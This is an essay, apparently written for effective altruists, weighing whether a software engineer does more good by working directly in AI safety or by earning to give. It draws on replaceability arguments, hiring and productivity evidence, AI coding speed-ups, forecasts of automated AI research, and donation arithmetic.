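*Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2013), the source of the original replaceability argument, describes a graduate called Sophie who could save ten lives a week as a charity's doctor. If she turned the job down, the charity would hire someone slightly less efficient, who might save nine, so Sophie's own contribution is one life a week. She could instead take a lucrative job and donate two-thirds of her salary. Whoever would otherwise have taken that job would probably have donated very little, so nearly all the money Sophie gives is extra.

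MacAskill guessed that a typical graduate would make 40 times as much difference by donating as by working for a charity. The graduate could pay for two charity workers, at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one they would have joined, and half the good done in their own charity job would have happened anyway (2 × 10 × 2 = 40). Only the last factor of two comes from replaceability. The factor of ten disappears for an engineer choosing between working for an AI safety organisation and donating to it.

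Two years later Todd thought people were taking the argument too far. In 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), he pointed out that the employer might find nobody else at the same salary. Even if it did, its first choice might be much better than its second. And if the first choice took the job, the runner-up would be free to do something useful elsewhere. So a worker achieves less than they seem to, but how much less depends on the particular job. Todd apologised for earlier advice that might have put people off working at good organisations.

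In a recorded conversation, Koehler, Todd and colleagues (2020), *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, he listed four things to consider, using medicine as his example:

- One more doctor in a country with 100,000 does less good than the average doctor, because the others already treat the most urgent cases.
- One more person willing to be a doctor pushes pay down slightly, so hospitals hire slightly more doctors. The total rises by somewhere between zero and one.
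- Some surgeons are much better than others on the same salary, so losing one of them costs patients more than the pay scale suggests.
- Anyone who loses out on the job goes and does something else.

Todd guessed that the second effect halves a worker's contribution on average. He thought this was small compared with the uncertainty about how much good an organisation does, and told people to pay more attention to the organisation's impact and to personal fit. But the size of the effect can still vary greatly between jobs.

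### Three hiring situations

Suppose an engineer's work would be worth $400,000 a year to an AI safety employer. After $170,000 in salary and $50,000 in management time, the net value would be $180,000. R, the yearly donation the employer would accept in the engineer's place, depends on what the employer would otherwise do.

| Situation | What happens without the engineer | R |
|---|---|---|
| One post and a close runner-up | Someone with a net value of $150,000 takes it | $30,000 |
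| An employer that hires everyone above a bar | The employer has one engineer fewer | $180,000 |
| A post nobody else can fill | The post stays empty | $180,000 |

In the first case, what the engineer adds depends on how good the runner-up is. The leaders who answered the 2024 survey valued getting their first choice rather than their second at about a third of what they would want for leaving the post unfilled. With a runner-up like that, R here would be $60,000. People who do the hiring have very different impressions of the gap between finalists. A recruiter with more than six years' experience at one effective altruism organisation couldn't remember two finalists who were indistinguishable, and guessed that the best might be twice as good as the next. Another, who mostly hired for operations posts, often found the final choice pretty arbitrary.

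If the best candidate is twice as good as the runner-up, the runner-up's work would be worth $200,000 but would cost $220,000. The employer should then leave the post empty rather than hire the runner-up, and R rises to the full $180,000.

Todd thought in 2020 that technical AI safety research was in the second situation, because many groups had spare money and anyone good enough could usually get a job. METR may still be in that situation, since it wants several times its present staff. But employers eventually stop growing. Suppose one reaches its intended size after two years and the engineer stays for four. From the third year, the engineer fills a place that someone else would have had. If that person's net value would have been $60,000, R falls to $120,000, and its average over the four years is $150,000.

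Filling an empty post can also add less than it seems. If the employer would have found someone equally good after six months, the engineer adds $90,000 in total, or $22,500 a year over a four-year stay, which is less than in the case with the close runner-up. An engineer should therefore ask how long a post has been open and what the employer will do if it stays open.

Fellowships with a fixed number of places and large organisations with headcount limits are in the first situation. Senior posts are more often in the other two. Premise 4 is therefore much easier to defend for an engineer who can work without supervision than for someone starting out.

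### What the runner-up does instead

R covers only what one employer gains. Todd had already argued in his master's thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (2012), that comparing a worker with one replacement was too simple, because each replacement leaves a gap that somebody else may fill.

Suppose AI safety has three posts and four candidates, who would produce net values of $180,000, $150,000, $110,000 and $80,000 in any of the posts. If the best candidate stays in industry, the other three fill the posts and produce $340,000. If the best candidate joins, the total is $440,000. The employer that hires the best candidate instead of the runner-up gains only $30,000, but the field gains $100,000, because the candidate left without a post is the weakest. If the runner-up instead fills a post that would have stayed empty, all four have posts and the field gains the full $180,000.

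This is why Todd thinks that even an easily replaced worker does some good. If someone equally capable would have taken the job, that person is now free to do other work. His interviewer, Arden Koehler, objected that if there are only 100 good posts and all are full, the freed person has nowhere useful to go. Todd agreed that this could make people more replaceable, though the freed person could still earn to give.

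Koehler's objection is strong for junior people in 2026, when fellowships are producing far more of them than the field has been hiring. It is weaker for people who reach the last round of hiring, because they often get another good offer at about the same time, and some employers recommend strong finalists to each other.

Taking a safety post could also do harm if the runner-up goes into capabilities work instead. One online forum user proposed that safety organisations hire as many people as possible to keep them out of capabilities. Another replied that this would encourage people to try capabilities work so that safety organisations would hire them.

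### When a new recruit costs more than they add

Junior staff take up senior people's time, and in their first year that time can be worth more than the work they produce. In the invented figures below, an hour of a senior researcher's time is worth $300, and the recruit needs six hours of it a week in the first year, three in the second and two in the third.

| Year | Value of work | Salary | Senior time | Net value |
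|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $150,000 | $120,000 | $90,000 | −$60,000 |
| 2 | $250,000 | $130,000 | $45,000 | $75,000 |
| 3 | $320,000 | $140,000 | $30,000 | $150,000 |

After two years, the employer is only $15,000 ahead, and it is still behind if we count the cost of hiring. One experienced manager reports spending 50 to 60 hours on each search for a new team member and expects colleagues to spend about as long in total. At $300 an hour, their combined time costs about $33,000.

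If the employer would otherwise have left the post empty, R in the first year is −$60,000, so the employer would be better off that year without the recruit, even at the salary shown. But if it would have hired another junior who needed just as much help, the cost of supervision cancels out, and R depends only on which of the two does better work. So a junior engineer can have a small positive R in a post that loses the employer money.

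Someone who leaves after a year has cost the employer $60,000. The field recovers that investment if they move to another AI safety organisation, but loses it if they go back to industry. Where senior researchers already have as many juniors as they can supervise, as MATS's interviewees reported, a new recruit also takes help away from the others.

An experienced software engineer should become useful sooner, at least in a job that is mostly engineering, because they may not need anyone to check their code.

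### How much better the best candidate is

R is small when the runner-up is almost as good as the person hired, so it depends on how widely candidates differ. Robert Wiblin compared two possibilities in 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019). If ability follows a bell curve, as height roughly does, the gap between the best two applicants shrinks as more people apply and settles at about 0.3 standard deviations. If ability is distributed more like income, with most people near the bottom and a few far above them, the gap can grow as more people apply.

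In one such distribution, the best of 100 applicants typically produces about 12 times as much as the median applicant, and the second-best about nine times as much. With 1,000 applicants, they produce about 25 and 19 times as much. The best applicant's percentage lead over the second-best is slightly smaller in the larger pool, but the employer loses more work if the best applicant declines the job. Fierce competition for a job therefore doesn't prove that the person hired is easy to replace.

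Research seems closer to the second possibility. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (Bertolotti, Myers and Tham, 2025) uses a survey that asked professors at about 150 American institutions how much salary they would give up for more research funding or fewer administrative duties. Their answers indicate how productive they expect to be with extra money or time. By this measure, researchers at the 90th percentile were about 29 times as productive as those at the 10th, within narrow fields and after adjusting for other differences.

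Bertolotti and colleagues regard this as a plausible upper bound. It rests on hypothetical choices and on what researchers believe about themselves, and it can't separate ability from advantages that successful people have built up over a career.

Luck also makes past results look more unequal than future ones will be. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), a review by Todd and Max Daniel, compares this to a lottery, where every ticket has the same chance but the prizes are very unequal. They still found some differences in science predictable. For instance, people who score high in the International Mathematical Olympiad at school tend to publish more later. In many ordinary jobs, the top 10% of workers produce only about a quarter of the output, so they are on average about three times as productive as everyone else.

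Programmers are supposed to be an exception, and technology companies often talk about the "10x engineer". Part of the evidence is a 1960s study by Harold Sackman and colleagues. *Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Engineering* (2020) criticizes this study for covering only 12 developers and drawing conclusions from the extremes. It also cites a 2019 finding that a developer who is productive on one task isn't necessarily productive on another.

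Research at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, summarised in Slashdot's *Programmer Moneyball*, suggests that much of the variation between programmers comes from a few very weak ones and from each person's good and bad days. Without these effects, the best programmers aren't far ahead of normal ones. One unpublished study claims that nearly 10% of engineers do almost no work, but *No Silver Bullets* (2025) criticises it for relying on an opaque machine-learning model trained on experts' ratings of just 70 code changes.

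If this is right, an employer who has screened out the weakest applicants for a standard software job will usually have a runner-up who is nearly as good as the person hired. The gap between the two is likely to be larger where the engineer also helps choose the experiments, since that is closer to research.

Pay is a poor guide to how much difference an additional engineer makes. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) estimates that the best-paid AI researchers earn over $30 million a year, while postdoctoral researchers earn around $50,000. Even a small advantage is worth a lot to a company whose models serve almost a billion people. Suppose a company can run only ten large experiments at a time, and a star learns something from three of them while a very good researcher learns something from two. Hiring more very good researchers may not produce the third insight,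 so the company will pay far more for someone who is only 50% better.

### Should only exceptional people apply?

Large differences between workers make it important for employers to find the best person, but they aren't a reason for everyone else to stay away, because neither applicants nor employers can reliably tell who the best person is. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, scores on even the best assessments correlate only moderately with later job performance. Suppose the correlation is 0.5, ability follows a bell curve, and the top two candidates' scores are 0.3 standard deviations apart. The runner-up would do the job better than the top scorer about 45% of the time.

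Wiblin found that errors like these shrink the real gap between the top candidates, which lowers R. But they also give an applicant who isn't the best a fair chance of an offer. He encouraged people to apply for jobs they didn't expect to get, partly because many underestimate themselves and partly because a job lasts much longer than an application. A 3% chance of a three-year job with an R of $30,000 a year is worth $2,700 on average, which is a reasonable return on a day or two of work.

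The chance of being the best applicant falls quickly as more people apply. On a bell curve, someone two standard deviations above average has about an 80% chance of being the best of ten applicants but only a 10% chance of being the best of 100. Todd estimated that the average candidate for normal jobs must pursue 10 to 100 positions to have a high chance of getting one.

Employers' answers also count against a rule that only exceptional people should apply. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports that several leaders of AI safety organisations thought one to three years of relevant experience and a short course or fellowship could be enough, except for technical AI research, which many engineers want to do.

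It makes more sense to think about R after an offer than before an application. Suppose an employer is filling ten posts from one pool of applicants. If any of the ten says no, the employer will hire the eleventh. Wiblin calculated that, in his second distribution, the gap between the tenth and eleventh is only a twentieth of the gap between the first and second. The eleventh can therefore replace the tenth with almost no loss, but may be far worse than the first. Some employers will tell a candidate how close the decision was, so it is worth asking.

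### Could taking the job do harm?

An engineer who joins an AI company might speed up capabilities work, but this can seem excusable if someone else would have done the job anyway. MacAskill argued that an altruist could work for an oil company and donate the salary, as long as the person who would otherwise have taken the job would do at least as much damage. An engineer could make the same argument about helping to build more powerful AI.

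Todd replied that if replaceability halves the harm, "50% of a lot of harm is still a lot of harm". The excuse that someone else would do the job anyway is also weakest for the best engineers, because someone who is much better than the runner-up at improving AI models will speed up their development more than the runner-up would have. It would be inconsistent for an engineer to claim to be irreplaceable in safety work but perfectly replaceable in capabilities work.

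Epoch AI's account suggests that one more ordinary researcher may not speed up a leading AI company very much, because computing power limits how many experiments it can run. This is less reassuring about engineers, because one who reduces the computing power each experiment needs lets the company run more experiments.

People who train for AI safety sometimes end up working at these companies but outside their safety teams. Clay estimated that about 30 of the former fellows in the LinkedIn study, or 4.5%, had done so. Some may work on security or policy, so the share in capabilities could be lower. But the estimate leaves out people on safety teams whose research also makes models more useful. It also can't show how many would have joined AI companies without a fellowship.

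The acceptable risk of ending up in capabilities work depends on how harmful that work is. If a year of it does as much harm as a year of safety work does good, a job at an AI company is worth taking as long as the risk is below 50%. If it does three times as much harm, the limit is 25%. Nobody knows the ratio, and people who think advanced AI is very likely to cause a catastrophe will put it much higher than others do.

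The best argument for working inside an AI company is access to its newest models. Kevin Frazier and Bharat Chandar, two academics who decided against it, acknowledge in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026) that staff at these companies use models months ahead of those available to the public. Some safety research is possible only with such access, and someone has to build the results into the products. These companies are also good places to learn engineering from very capable colleagues.

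But Frazier and Chandar worry that as the companies draw people out of universities, society will lose the expertise it needs to govern AI. Working at the companies can also change people. MacAskill warned that altruists in lucrative jobs might gradually adopt their colleagues' values, and suggested that they announce their intentions publicly so that abandoning them would be embarrassing. Employees who own shares also have a financial reason to believe that their company's progress is good for the world.

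The effect of taking a safety job also depends on who would otherwise have filled it. If an outsider takes a post that would have gone to one of the company's existing engineers, that engineer may stay in capabilities work. If the outsider declines, the engineer might move from capabilities to safety.

Jobs in government and nonprofits avoid much of this problem. The AI Security Institute and METR test models that other organisations build, so an engineer there is much less likely to drift into making models more powerful. The work still carries some risk, because a developer may learn what to improve from a good test of what its model can do. There are also few such jobs, and many require experience.

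The nonprofit or government post is usually the safer choice for a strong engineer with both kinds of offer, unless the work depends on access that only the company can give. Before accepting the company's offer, the engineer should find out who decides what the safety team works on and how often its members move to other teams.

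## What AI that writes code does to an engineer's value

Jones and 80,000 Hours made their case for hiring engineers when only people could write large amounts of good software. At the leading AI companies, AI now writes most of the code. This could undermine premise 3, because a field that can use AI for engineering work may not lack engineers. It could also undermine premise 4, because a weaker candidate with good AI tools may do the job as well as a stronger one.

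### How much code AI writes

By June 2026, Claude was writing 80% of Anthropic's production code, according to Stan's *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause* (2026). Google's chief executive said that April that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous fall, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). At Stripe, AI agents produce more than 1,300 accepted code changes a week that contain no human-written code, according to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026).

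These figures measure how widely companies use AI, not how much more they achieve with it. Google's engineers still approve the code, and somebody has to decide what it should do. Other companies probably use AI for less of their code. Sonar, which makes tools for checking code, surveyed 1,149 technology professionals, who estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025.

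Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. That doesn't make them eight times as productive. Suppose research output is the square root of code multiplied by the square root of everything else, such as planning experiments and interpreting results. Eight times as much code then multiplies output by 2.8. If half of the new code is padding, output only doubles.

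### What studies of the speed-up found

In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers working on their own projects, randomly choosing the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers took about 20% longer on those tasks, though they thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

A second trial began in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. The raw results suggested that AI saved returning developers 18% of their time and new recruits 4%. But *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) called the data unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, so the trial probably missed the people who gained most. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it couldn't accurately time people who ran several AI agents at once.

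Surveys suggest larger gains. METR asked 349 technical workers in early 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Speed and value can differ because AI makes it easy to do things that weren't worth doing before, such as building a dashboard nobody needs. Even the lower figures may be too high, since the developers in the first trial had misjudged their own speed. METR (2026) also criticised the framing and small sample of a staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence about risk, citing its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

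Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared firms that adopted AI tools at different times, using records of 300 million work events at 718 firms, including code changes and calendar entries. Coding became more productive, but the gains only partly carried over to software output or employment. With AI agents, the obstacle was code review. Reviews took longer, and reviewers left more comments and sent more changes back for revision.

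From August to October 2026, a small METR team examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Outsiders can't check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative.

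If AI really has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by far more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why in three steps:

1. Models improve through better methods and through more computing power for training. If only the methods improve faster, they have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. Cotra widens this to 2–3 times because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain.
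2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power doesn't change, the labour speed-up has to be the square of the first number, or about 4–9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up needed today is higher still, perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits Cotra's answer. But that answer depends heavily on how much faster overall progress has become. If overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast, and AI caused all of the increase, the first two steps of the calculation give a labour speed-up of about 2.6 to 3.2 times. That is close to the 2.8 times suggested by the amount of code.

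AI safety nonprofits probably gain less from AI that writes code than Anthropic does. Anthropic's staff have far more computing power and use models that outsiders can't get. Much of METR's evidence also concerns tasks with clear right answers, while safety researchers often have to work out what a good answer would be.

### When money can buy engineering

If $60,000 of computing power a year could do an engineer's whole job, no employer would pay an engineer $170,000 for it. A $120,000 donation could buy the work of two engineers. The shortage of talent would become a shortage of funds, and the engineer would do more good by donating.

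For now, AI usually does only part of an engineer's job. In the made-up example below, an engineer needs eight weeks to code an experiment and two weeks to design it and check the results. One rival codes more slowly, and another takes longer on the design and checking. AI then cuts the coding to one week for all three.

| | Weeks per experiment before AI | Experiments in 48 weeks before AI | Experiments in 48 weeks with AI |
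|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer | 8 + 2 | 4.8 | 16 |
| The slower coder | 10 + 2 | 4 | 16 |
| The slower designer and checker | 8 + 4 | 4 | 9.6 |

Before AI, the engineer completed 0.8 more experiments a year than either rival. With AI, that lead disappears over the rival who codes more slowly, but grows to 6.4 experiments a year over the rival who is slower at designing and checking. So AI makes an engineer who stands out mainly for fast coding easier to replace, and one with unusually good judgement harder to replace. This means premise 4 can be true of one strong programmer but not of another at the same employer.

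AI also changes how many engineers an employer needs. A team running 48 experiments a year would have needed ten engineers before and would need three now. It might still keep all ten if it had 160 experiments worth running and could afford the computing power for them. But somebody has to think of the extra 112 experiments, and senior researchers with good ideas were already scarce.

### Should donors buy AI labour instead?

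The LessWrong author who estimated donations to the field at $1.6 billion for 2026 would probably spend most of the money on computing power if put in charge of all AI safety philanthropy. The author would spend it during an "intelligence explosion", when AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. The computing power would run AI systems that do safety research, along with experiments and training, and perhaps work on keeping AI under control.

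The author has serious doubts about the plan, because donors may not be able to buy computing power at that point or use it well, and few people have worked on the problem. The author guesses that each $1 billion spent this way would lower the chance of an AI takeover by about 0.04 percentage points, or perhaps 0.1 if donors invested better beforehand, but calls these numbers very unstable. The proposal is also the author's main project, so readers should expect some enthusiasm.

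The same author estimates that $1 billion given to the best nonprofits today would do almost four times as much good as the 0.04-point figure represents. The proposal recommends spending most of the money on computing power only because the author expects donors to have far more than nonprofits can spend, so it is a weak argument against hiring a good engineer now.

Money can replace an engineer only if someone will sell a substitute. AI companies control the most capable models and much of the computing power, and they may want to keep both for themselves just when donors want to buy. Safety groups might therefore need to sign contracts for access in advance. They would still need skilled engineers to negotiate those contracts and to build systems that use the computing power well.

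### Work that may become more valuable

Someone still has to choose what the AI should work on. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). In late 2025, the technical organisations that MATS interviewed still mostly wanted people who could quickly run experiments within an existing research programme. But most expected people who could create new research programmes to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over the daily experimental work.

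Chen and Stratton found a bottleneck in checking code. MATS heard that experienced engineers notice when AI has designed code badly and tell it what to fix, while junior engineers more often accept the code, which someone has to rewrite later. Safety researchers have an extra reason to check carefully, since a hidden error in a test could make a dangerous model look safe. An engineer who uses one model to test another also has to consider whether both might make the same mistake.

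An engineer who runs 20 agents has to divide the work among them, notice when one is stuck and stop any that do something they shouldn't. This is closer to managing a team than to programming. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how well they can oversee and interrupt their agents. If companies and governments adopt such measures, they will need engineers to build the monitoring systems and check the published figures.

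Security work is likely to grow too, because agents that can change code and run experiments need access to valuable systems, and each permission gives an attacker another possible way in. AI can do some of the defence, but a small organisation still needs someone who can decide what an agent may access and who will take responsibility if something goes wrong.

AI can't easily replace a person's access to institutions. METR could study Anthropic because the company trusted particular people with confidential data and staff agreed to speak to them. The two organisations also had to negotiate what METR could publish. Even if a model had analysed the spreadsheets, people would still have had to arrange access to them. Policy work depends on similar relationships, and MATS's interviewees expected people skills to become more important.

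Some of these advantages may not last, because better AI reviewers could remove the bottleneck in checking and AI systems are getting better at choosing research questions. For now, Premise 3 holds for engineers who can judge and direct AI's work. It is much weaker for people whose main strength is turning a clear specification into code. MATS's interviewees expected demand for junior staff who mostly do that to fall within two to five years.

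### Can engineers still count on high pay?

Engineers who earn to give rely on the same skills as those who work directly on safety, so AI's ability to write code is not in itself a reason to choose donating over direct work. If AI replaces engineers at safety organisations, it will probably replace many at technology companies too.

The evidence so far doesn't point to sudden mass replacement. Chen and Stratton found that employment at their 718 firms changed less than the gains in coding productivity would suggest. People still had to review the code, but this will protect jobs only as long as human review remains a bottleneck. Some employers have become more reluctant to hire. According to *Vibe Coding*, the online shopping company Shopify told teams to show why AI couldn't do a job before asking for more staff. Pay at the top remains very high, and METR has advertised salaries of up to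 $503,000, but those jobs are unusual and are a poor guide to what an ordinary web developer will earn in 2028.

For a donor, the main question is how long the salary will last. An engineer who plans to give $100,000 a year for ten years would give $1 million with a secure job. A 20% chance each year of losing the high salary for good cuts the expected total to about $450,000, and a 50% chance cuts it to about $200,000. An engineer comparing the two careers should apply the same risk to the safety job, because it would be unfair to compare ten years of direct work with two years of donations.

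Donors can protect themselves in a way that workers can't, by owning shares in the companies that sell AI. If AI destroys programmers' salaries, those shares may rise, so an engineer who owns some could keep giving after losing a job. This protection is less useful to the field as a whole because so much of its funding already depends on AI shares.

Earning to give would make the most sense if AI could do much of a safety engineer's work while technology companies still paid their own engineers well. Each donated dollar would then buy more engineering, and the donor would still have a salary. This may be partly true now, but it is unlikely to last because technology companies can buy the same AI.

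### If AI can replace researchers in 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. By their definition, this means roughly that a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

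They used several methods, four of which gave these dates for the first milestone:

| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| The group's main model, adjusted to match METR's estimate of AI's effect | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July to September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending workers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

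The methods rely partly on the same evidence, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. METR's report on Anthropic influenced the forecast most. The group converted METR's findings into a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI. In August, even the group's most aggressive model had given this less than a 4% chance. If METR is wrong about Anthropic, or Anthropic is unusual, much of the forecast will be wrong.

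The group's dates have moved a lot in one year. In April, one member's median date for the automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed, but the big revision came less than three months later. These shifts are a reason to take the evidence seriously without planning a career around a particular month.

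Human researchers may still be useful after AI reaches the milestone. A company might prefer AI alone to people alone and still do better with both. People might go on setting goals, checking the most important results or dealing with governments. But there may not be enough of this work for everyone.

Long retraining looks risky on this forecast. Becoming a senior researcher takes an engineer roughly three to six years, so someone who starts in December 2026 will finish between late 2029 and late 2032. Preparing for a research engineering job takes two to twelve months, which leaves up to ten months for useful work before the end of 2027.

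How much this matters depends on what those months are worth. Suppose there is a 60% chance that AI makes both sets of skills worthless at the end of 2027, and that otherwise they stay useful until the end of 2036. Six months of training then gives an expected 4.1 years of useful work, while four years of training gives 2.4. The longer training is the better choice if each year of work after it is at least 1.7 times as valuable as a year after the shorter training. Without the risk that the skills become worthless in 2027, that figure would be 1.6, so the forecast alone changes the answer little.

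It changes much more if work done just before AI takes over is especially important. If safety work in 2027 were worth ten times as much as ordinary work because it affected how companies build the first superhuman researchers, the longer training would need to make each later year 2.8 times as valuable. Therefore, people who expect AI soon and think the next year will be decisive have a strong reason to take a useful job now, even if it does little for their long-term career.

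Saving to donate later carries a similar risk. An engineer who plans to build up savings until 2035 may lose the salary before then, or find that the most important decisions have already been made. But the LessWrong proposal needs money to be available when AI research speeds up. Short AI timelines are a good reason to avoid a slow plan, but not always a reason to give everything away immediately.

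If the forecast is wrong, an engineer who abandoned a doctorate to rush into a junior job could still lack research experience in 2031, when the field might still be short of senior researchers. Someone who had given away their emergency savings would be worse off too. But the forecast could be wrong by more than a year and still make long retraining doubtful. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. They calculated that at 65%, the scenario's rise from fully automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Most people who start training now would not be senior researchers by then.

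For most engineers, it makes sense to take steps that would be useful either way. They can apply for jobs now, keep any retraining under a year, and favour roles where they learn to direct and check AI systems. A doctorate is easier to justify if the student can do useful safety research from the first year, because that work has value even if AI overtakes the student before graduation.

A deliberate slowdown would strengthen the case for longer training. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for companies to work together to pace the development of the most advanced AI. If they did, engineers would have more years to use what they had learned, and governments would need technically skilled people to check that every company kept to the agreement.

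## What an engineer's donations can buy

How much an engineer can give depends mainly on pay. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that the median software developer earned $135,980 in May 2025. The lowest-paid tenth earned less than $82,460 and the highest-paid tenth more than $214,670, according to Wagedex, which republishes the official data. These figures leave out company shares, which can be a large part of an engineer's pay. Hakia (2026) cites a median of about $190,000, including shares and bonuses, among users of the salary site Levels.fyi, many of whom work for large technology companies.

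The table shows how much a single person could give and, in brackets, how much they would have left after the gift and federal taxes. The tax calculations use the 2026 rates in Taxo's *2026 Tax Brackets and Standard Deduction*, include payroll taxes and exclude state income tax. The $350,000 is an assumed salary for a senior engineer at a large technology company.

| Yearly pay | Giving 10% | Giving 30% | Giving 50% |
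|---|---|---|---|
| $136,000 | $13,600 ($91,000 left) | $40,800 ($69,000 left) | $68,000 ($48,000 left) |
| $190,000 | $19,000 ($123,000 left) | $57,000 ($94,000 left) | $95,000 ($65,000 left) |
| $350,000 | $35,000 ($218,000 left) | $105,000 ($172,000 left) | $175,000 ($122,000 left) |

If an engineer on median pay needs $60,000 a year to live on, they can give 30% and still save $9,000 a year, but would be $12,000 short after giving half. With the same living costs, an engineer paid $350,000 can give half and still save $62,000 a year. State taxes, children or high rent would leave less money in each case.

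Tax relief helps large donors most. The engineer on $350,000 who gives away $175,000 has about $124,000 less to spend, because the gift lowers the tax bill. The engineer on median pay who gives 10% saves almost no tax, because US taxpayers can deduct either their donations and certain other expenses or a standard amount. The standard amount is $16,100 for a single person in 2026, according to Fox Business' *IRS reveals 2026 tax adjustments with changes from 'big, beautiful bill'*.

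### What people actually give

Most people who say they are earning to give donate far less than this. Rethink Priorities, a research group, surveyed the effective altruism movement and found that the median respondent gave $528 in 2019, and that 1.3% of donors gave 60% of the money. Those figures include students and people in direct work. Among respondents who said they were earning to give, the median donation was $2,000, or 4.58% of income. About 30% of this group gave at least a tenth of their income, and 38% gave less than $1,000.

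Many of them were new to the movement. Among those who had joined between 2009 and 2014, the median donation was around $20,000, and the median share of income donated was around 20%. People may give more as their careers progress, or the less generous ones may have left and stopped answering surveys. Some may also be saving to give later. These data are old, but the 2024 survey had no question about how much people earning to give donated. In that survey, 15% of respondents said that earning to give was their main strategy, the same share that MacAskill and his colleagues had recommended in 2015.

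There is little evidence on how many people keep giving. Thomas reported that 184 people who took three of the movement's surveys gave more each year, but people who stop donating probably also stop answering the surveys. In another survey, people who had pledged to give at least 10% of their income reported giving a median of 7.22%, although some were students or had only just made the pledge.

If one donor in ten stopped giving each year, a plan to donate $40,800 a year for a decade would raise about $266,000 on average, not $408,000. An engineer comparing the two careers should use the amount they are likely to give, not what they could afford. Someone who could afford to give $40,800 but would give only $2,000 should take the average junior post, where R is about $30,000.

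### What a gift pays for in AI safety

The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Software Engineer* advertises a job at Gray Swan for $110,000 to $185,000. Gray Swan is a company and isn't funded by donations, but nonprofits that want similar engineers have to compete with its pay. Benefits, payroll taxes, computing and a manager's time could easily bring the full cost of one technical worker to $200,000 a year.

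The next table uses that figure. It also assumes that a three-month fellowship place costs $40,000, including the stipend, housing and office space, and that a small grant, such as one for finishing a paper, is $10,000.

| Yearly donation | Share of one technical worker | Fellowship places | Small grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| $13,600 | 7% | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| $40,800 | 20% | 1.0 | 4.1 |
| $95,000 | 48% | 2.4 | 9.5 |
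| $175,000 | 88% | 4.4 | 17.5 |

Even the engineer giving half of $350,000 can't quite pay for one researcher at an American organisation, so the student who hoped that one tech salary could support several there was too optimistic. The same gift could support almost three independent researchers who each live on $60,000 in a cheaper city, though they might have nobody to supervise them.

A donation that covers a fifth of a salary is still useful. If an employer hires one more person for every $200,000 it raises, a gift of $40,800 has about a one in five chance of making the next hire possible. When programmes already train more people than the field takes on, fellowship places may be worse value than they look, and it might do more good to help pay a strong former fellow who has a supervisor but no salary.

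These sums are small compared with what foundations spend. About 880 engineers on median pay would each have to give 30% of a year's pay to match the $36 million grant to Redwood Research that Stan describes.

### Where a small donor has the advantage

An engineer may know people whom no grantmaker has met. Suppose a former colleague wants three months off to try safety research and needs $15,000. A grantmaker would have to interview the colleague and check their references, which could take time worth far more than the grant. The engineer has already watched the colleague work for two years. But friendship can distort judgement, so the engineer should ask whether they would fund a stranger with the same record.

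Small donors can also support work that a large foundation avoids. Before donating, they should ask the applicant what reasons the foundation gave, and then talk to someone who thinks the project is a mistake.

Political donations are another case, because US law limits how much one person can give a candidate. In the 2026 federal elections the limit was $3,500 per election, with the primary and the general election counting separately. A billionaire and an engineer could therefore each give a candidate up to $7,000, and 200 engineers could together give $1.4 million. Charitable foundations can't give to candidates. Rich donors can still spend as much as they like through outside groups, but these groups can't coordinate their spending with the candidate. Political donations aren't tax-deductible, and only US citizens and permanent residents can make them.

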